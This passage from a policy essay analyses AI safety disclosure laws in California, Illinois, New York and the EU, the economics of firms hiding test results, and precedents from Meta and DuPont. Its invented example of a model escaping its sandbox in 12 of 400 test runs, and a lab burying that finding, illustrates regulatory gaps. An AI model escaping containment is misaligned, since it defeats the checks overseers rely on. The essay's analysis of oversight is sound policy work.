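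The AI Act gives the Commission stronger powers than any of the three states. From August 2, 2026, it can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines. A lab with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $300 million. The Commission can use these powers to compare a lab's confidential report with its public summary, but outsiders will learn of a difference only if the Commission acts.

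### Proposals in Congress

The US has no federal law of this kind. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, that would make the states' approach national. Labs would report to CAISI, the federal center that evaluates AI models, on incidents and on how they reduce risks. CAISI would license the organizations that audit the labs. The draft would also override other state laws.

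By early December, members of Congress had made three broader proposals for a federal regulator that could block dangerous models, but none has become law. One would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see findings before the companies decided how to present them.

### The case for disclosure, and the objections

AEI calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A 2023 law requiring a specific test for dangerous chatbots might now be useless for agents that work in groups of a thousand. A duty to publish whatever tests the lab considers important stays relevant, but it lets the lab decide which tests those are.

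Moses objects that labs write most of these disclosures themselves, and asserts that their risk reports consistently understate threats. The evidence doesn't support "consistently", because METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in August. But the case for his remedy, more independent evaluators, doesn't depend on labs being dishonest, since Anthropic's own search for break-ins missed one in July by mistake.

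Cost is a weak objection to the rules as they stand, because they apply mainly to companies with more than $500 million in revenue that already publish system cards. Even a $5 million audit would be about 1% of revenue for the smallest company subject to it. Finding skilled auditors is harder than paying for them. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) says the delay until 2028 gives roughly a year and a half to train them.

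The security objection is stronger. An office that holds several labs' confidential risk summaries is an obvious target for spies, and each additional state that receives a copy creates another target. Short summaries limit the damage from a leak, but they also make it harder for officials to notice that something is missing. Letting an inspector read the full document at the lab would be safer than sending it to three state capitals.

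California lets labs redact what they need to in order to protect trade secrets, but nobody outside the lab routinely checks whether a redaction was necessary. Illinois's auditors could check if the audit provision, as enacted, gives them access to the unredacted text.

Complying with three similar state laws is not yet a serious burden, because a lab can prepare one framework and meet the shortest deadline, but labs have long complained that 50 states could write 50 different laws. OpenAI has endorsed the shared template as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState, and calls the process "reverse federalism". SB 53 lets California accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least equivalent. Rules from New York's new office could still make the laws less alike, but federal policy is the larger uncertainty. KPMG's *State AI Safety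 Laws* (2026) warns that a December 2025 executive order against state AI rules could lead to challenges to some of those rules.

None of the three states has solved the problem of reports going unread. After Enron collapsed, Congress required the Securities and Exchange Commission to review every listed company's filings at least once every three years. California could adopt a stricter version by having officials compare each quarterly summary with the lab's current system card and ask about any difference. Because there are only a handful of large developers, this might take a few people. They would need enough technical knowledge to recognize when a result called "moderate" in one document and "reassuring" in the other comes from the same test.

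### Gaps that remain legal

In the invented example from earlier, a lab's model escaped its sandbox in 12 of 400 test runs. If nobody was hurt, the escapes are probably not a critical safety incident in California, so the lab doesn't have to report them as one. If the lab uses the model only internally, SB 53 doesn't require it to publish anything about that model. The Office of Emergency Services may receive a summary some weeks later, which the public can't request, but only if the escapes formed part of an assessment of catastrophic risk.

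If the lab releases the model, it must summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, but it can open with its new safeguards and leave the escapes until page 180. It can give regulators the exact number of escapes while telling customers that it takes containment seriously. If it promised to suspend any model that escaped, it can drop the promise before the next test and publish the change within 30 days. It can also advertise the model as nearly impossible to contain, since SB 53 is poorly suited to addressing exaggeration. Some of this could still break consumer or securities law if the overall impression misleads buyers or investors.

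The lab could not legally tell the public that the model had never left its sandbox if that claim was material and concerned how the lab manages catastrophic risk. To enforce this, the attorney general would have to find out about the 12 runs.

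## Whether disclosure duties discourage labs from looking for risks

The invented lab could have avoided its legal trouble by never running the 400 tests. A duty to disclose findings applies only to labs that have them, so it may give labs a reason not to look for risks. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly for ordinary products. Some argue that firms will disclose bad news even if no law requires it, while others argue that a disclosure law can leave everyone knowing less.

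### Why a firm might volunteer bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie about the number but may stay vague or silent. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by giving the true number, even if the number is low and the seller has no competitors.

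Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold data but can't misreport it. The firm with the best news discloses it, which gives the firm with the second-best news a reason to disclose too, and so on until every firm has disclosed (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Silence is Safest*, 2018). Economists call this process unraveling. If labs behaved this way, a ban on false statements would be enough to get them to disclose, and duties to publish would add little.

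But the argument depends on conditions that mostly don't hold for labs. Grossman assumed that buyers can check a seller's statement without expense or effort, and that they know the seller has the information. Outsiders can't rerun a lab's tests on an unreleased model, and they often don't know which tests it ran.

Milgrom's result also requires buyers to notice when the salesman is holding something back. In a second version of the model, buyers can take in only some of the data, and the salesman reports the most favorable results. Suppose a dangerous AI model has an even chance of passing each of 20 independent safety tests, and the launch post has room for five results. More than 99% of the time, the lab will have at least five passes to report. Readers can allow for this only if they know there were 20 tests.

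People may also be too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran experiments in which one player could share information with another or withhold it. Players withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of system cards rarely get such feedback, because they seldom learn what a lab left out.

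Silence is also ambiguous if a firm's audiences want different things. A high score on a hacking test may attract a security company and alarm a regulator, so a lab that publishes no score could be hiding a high one or a low one. Finally, buyers in Grossman's model pay less for a bad product because its flaws affect them. But a bank that buys a coding model may not care whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon, so it has little reason to punish the lab for not disclosing that risk.

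### How forced disclosure can stop a test

In Grossman's example, the seller already knows how many apples are in the box. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that must pay to learn how dangerous their products are. If a firm says nothing, customers can't tell whether it found something bad or never looked.

Suppose that 30 of 100 models are dangerous and that labs test half of the models, chosen at random. They publish the 35 clean results and withhold the 15 bad ones. Of the 65 models with no published result, 30 are dangerous, so a model without a result has a 46% chance of being dangerous, compared with 30% for all models. This is a much weaker inference than in Grossman's example, where silence implies that the box is empty. Labs with bad results benefit because the public can't distinguish them from labs that never tested.

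A duty to disclose stops a lab from burying bad results, but it can also make testing unprofitable. Suppose a test costs 2 and has a 30% chance of finding a danger. A clean result earns the lab 10 in extra sales. A bad result costs it 40 if it must disclose the finding and nothing if it can bury it. Not testing is worth 0. On average, testing therefore earns the lab 5 if it can bury a bad result, but loses it 7 if it must disclose one.

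If the lab can bury bad results: 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5

If it must disclose them: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 − 2 = −7

The lab tests under the first rule but not under the second. The duty to disclose therefore leaves the public with no test results, good or bad, and the lab loses its chance to find and fix the danger. The lab will test again only if it would lose more than 7 by releasing an untested model. This is the argument for pairing a duty to disclose with a duty to test.

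The result depends heavily on how likely the lab thinks it is to find something.

| Chance that the test finds a danger | Value of testing if the lab can bury bad results | Value if it must disclose them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 3 |
| 30% | 5 | −7 |
| 50% | 3 | −17 |

A lab with a duty to disclose benefits from testing only if the chance of a bad result is below 16%, compared with 80% for a lab without one. The duty therefore has little effect on routine checks but discourages the tests most likely to find a danger, which the public needs most.

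Polinsky and Shavell showed that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, depending on whether the benefit of the extra testing under a voluntary rule outweighs the harm from firms hiding bad results. In an earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), Shavell was more favorable to mandatory disclosure. He found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and concluded that sellers should have to disclose. Some information only helps its owner get a better price, so society loses little if nobody acquires it. A lab's test for weapons risk is different, because the lab can use the result to prevent harm.

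*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* qualifies Shavell's conclusion. If sellers know more than buyers even before investigating, mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome, and voluntary disclosure is sometimes better. Labs are in this position, since staff who have trained a model usually have some idea of what a test will find.

Liability could solve the problem without any disclosure rule. Polinsky and Shavell showed that if firms must pay for all the harm they cause, whether or not they were careless, customers need not worry about the risk, and mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. But this works only if the firm can pay, and Anthropic warned investors that even insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

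The example also assumes that a lab can choose not to know about a risk, which is often untrue. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that technology companies routinely collect data on how their products affect people. AI labs likewise have to measure how well a model writes code in order to improve it, so they will learn something about its hacking ability whatever the law requires. A trial of how much a model helps a novice grow a pathogen has much less commercial use, so it would be easier to drop.

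There is no public evidence that SB 53 has led labs to drop tests that look for risks. Anthropic kept publishing detailed system cards after the law took effect. But outsiders can't count the tests a lab decided not to run, so the best evidence comes from other industries and products.

### Meta's research on children in virtual reality

In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers. In 2025, six current and former researchers at Meta, Instagram's parent company, alleged that the company had responded to the leak by controlling what its staff could find out. According to AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025), they claimed that lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed sensitive studies to "establish plausible deniability" about harm to young users of Meta's virtual reality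 headsets.

Two of the six testified under oath in September 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026) contains the transcript. Cayce Savage testified that Meta hired her in 2022 as the first researcher dedicated to children's safety in its virtual reality software, eight years after it bought the headset business. She told senators that Meta had not let her do the research she needed to say what percentage of children came to harm.

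In written answers, her colleague Jason Sattizahn alleged that lawyers had refused whole studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the knowledge (*Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, 2025). After one of his studies found emotional and psychological harm, particularly to women, a company lawyer allegedly told him to remove all survey questions on those subjects. He wrote that when he objected, the lawyer replied, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it."

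Meta disputes this account. Its spokespeople said the company had no blanket ban on research about children under 13, that it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022, and that its lawyers never edit results. They also said privacy law requires companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. They called the allegations "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative".

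Sattizahn answered that he had never alleged a blanket ban. He wrote that the deleted data did not identify a child and came from an interview with the child's mother, who had consented. He also argued that the number of studies doesn't matter if the company designs them to avoid finding harm.

The 180 studies show that Meta didn't stop looking for risks, but they are consistent with what the researchers allege. A list of every study that staff proposed, including those lawyers refused, would help settle whether the researchers are right, as would drafts from before and after legal review. The six say they gave Congress thousands of pages of documents, so their case doesn't rest on memory alone, though they would have chosen which documents to include.

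Even if the allegations are true, they show the effect of a leak rather than of a disclosure law. A leak embarrasses the company that did the research but not competitors that did none. A law that made every company run and publish the same studies would remove that disadvantage. But leaks and disclosure laws both give companies a reason to avoid having bad results on file. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suspect that leaked studies are a small part of what technology companies have suppressed. They may be right, but nobody can estimate the total from leaks.

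### A reporting duty for chemical companies

American chemical companies have worked under a rule of this kind since 1977. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that one of its chemicals presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. A company that has never studied its chemical has no such information to report.

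DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon. The EPA alleged that in 1981 the company found PFOA in the blood of pregnant workers at a West Virginia plant and learned that at least one of them had passed it to her fetus. By the EPA's account, DuPont also found the chemical in local drinking water in the 1980s. The agency learned of these results only in 2001, from a lawyer who was suing the company on behalf of residents.

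In 2005, DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million fine and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. It admitted no liability and said it had interpreted the reporting rules differently from the EPA. The EPA called the fine its largest ever civil administrative penalty, but the whole settlement came to less than 0.1% of DuPont's revenue that year. In 2017, DuPont and its former subsidiary Chemours agreed to pay $671 million, roughly 40 times the 2005 total, to settle about 3,550 injury claims over PFOA.

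DuPont kept testing blood and water for years while the reporting duty was in force, which doesn't fit the theory that such a duty stops companies from looking. Other companies had also kept testing. When the EPA offered in 1991 to cap penalties for companies that searched their files for studies they should have reported, more than 100 handed over about 10,000 studies and reports.

A likely explanation is that companies didn't expect the EPA to catch them. In the worked example, suppose a hidden bad result has a 10% chance of coming out, which would cause the lab to lose 60 (the original 40 plus a fine of 20). Testing and hiding any bad result is then worth 5 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 60 = 3.2, so the lab does that. If better enforcement raises the chance of exposure to 40%, the value falls to −2.2 and the lab stops testing. Because the lab's choice depends on how likely it is to be caught, DuPont's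 record is weak evidence of how a lab would behave under a well-enforced rule.

A duty to test would not make the lab honest either. If the lab would lose 10 by releasing an untested model, it would do better to test, but it would lose 7 by disclosing the result and only 2.2 by hiding it, so it would hide it. With a 40% chance of exposure, the lab would prefer to disclose only if it lost more than 100 when exposed.

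### Requiring the tests

The most direct remedy is to stop labs from releasing a model, or using it widely inside the company, until they have run certain tests. SB 53 comes close by requiring large labs to follow the testing plans in their own frameworks, but the labs write those plans. The penalty also has to be large enough. If each unit in the example is $1 million, skipping the test has to cost the lab more than $7 million, but SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A ban on releasing the model would cost the lab far more than either amount.

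But officials may not know which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell mention that American bicycle makers must test brakes for a rider who weighs 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but don't have to test whether the smoke is toxic. AI changes much faster than bicycles do, and before July 2026 a regulator might well have required a test of whether one agent could leave its sandbox but missed the possibility that 1,200 agents would share a message board.

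US chemical law also gave companies a reason not to produce evidence of risk. For decades, the EPA generally could not order tests of a chemical without evidence that it might be dangerous or that people had substantial exposure to it. In 2005, congressional auditors found that the agency had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when it began its reviews. Congress made it easier for the EPA to order tests in 2016. A regulator of AI labs should be able to order a test without first showing that a model is dangerous.

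A lab can also run a required test badly, for instance by giving the model too little time or poor tools. Outside testers could reduce this problem by choosing some of the tests and checking how hard the lab tried.

### Confidential reports and limited protection

Labs have less reason to avoid finding bad results if those results do them less harm. In the example, a lab would benefit from testing even without a duty to test if its loss from reporting a bad result were below about 17, rather than 40. Reporting confidentially to a regulator might reduce the loss enough, because the lab would not immediately lose customers.

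But confidential reports can widen the gap between what insiders know and what the public hears, because the regulator learns about the danger and customers don't. Officials may also leave the reports unread, as California's law allows for summaries of internal use. A time limit on confidentiality would help. The regulator could publish the finding once the lab has fixed the problem, or after a set number of months if it hasn't.

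A safe harbor, or limited protection from liability, goes further. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and other aviation workers. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days, but not if the report concerns a crime or an accident. NASA has received well over a million reports and removes names before sharing them. Anonymity would be harder to preserve for AI labs, because there are so few that readers could often guess which one had reported.

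The EPA's 1991 offer is better evidence that companies respond to such protection, since it brought in thousands of studies. The main objection, which the offer also illustrates, is that companies that had broken the law for years paid less than they might have owed, and a company that expects another amnesty has a reason to wait for it. A lab might also report every minor fault to get immunity for the serious ones. The protection should therefore cover only fines, and only for faults that the lab reports within days of finding them. It should never cover claims by people whom the model has hurt. This narrower offer would attract fewer reports, because lawsuits can cost far more than fines, as they did for DuPont.

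### Keeping records and punishing deliberate ignorance

A duty to keep test records makes hidden results more likely to come out. It would need to cover transcripts, scores and monitoring logs, which SB 53's five-year rule on published documents does not cover. It should also cover plans for tests that the lab canceled and the reasons for canceling them. If Meta had been under such a duty, investigators could compare the studies its researchers proposed with the ones its lawyers allowed.

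People who know that a court may read their notes write fewer of them. Savage testified that a lawyer reviewed her reports to make sure they wouldn't create risk for Meta if they became public. A stricter rule on keeping records could push the frankest conversations into phone calls and leave only cautious memos for researchers to study. Labs could limit this by keeping mainly automatic logs, which don't depend on anyone's candor. But those logs may contain users' private conversations or instructions for making weapons, so the lab would have to guard them for years. Meta's defense of its deletions shows that privacy law can also conflict with a duty to keep data.

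The last remedy is to punish labs that avoid a test so they won't know the result. Courts already treat willful blindness as knowledge in some cases, but a statute could make it a separate offense to cancel or weaken a safety test for that reason. Of the five remedies, this one most directly addresses what the Meta researchers describe.

It is also the hardest to enforce. Labs skip thousands of possible tests because the tests are slow, expensive or unlikely to reveal much, and a prosecutor would have to prove that a lab skipped a particular one for a different reason. The best evidence would often be a conversation with a lawyer, which courts usually keep confidential, or an account from an employee, who may be afraid to give one. In 2026, Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Meta about allegations that it was still retaliating against whistleblowers.

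Higher penalties can even reduce disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes buyers damages if caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. As the damages or the chance of being caught rose, the seller disclosed less often. One reason may be that buyers who expect compensation have less reason to offer a lower price when the seller discloses nothing. That wouldn't apply to fines that labs pay to the state, but it is a reason to be careful about letting customers collect large damages for every undisclosed result.
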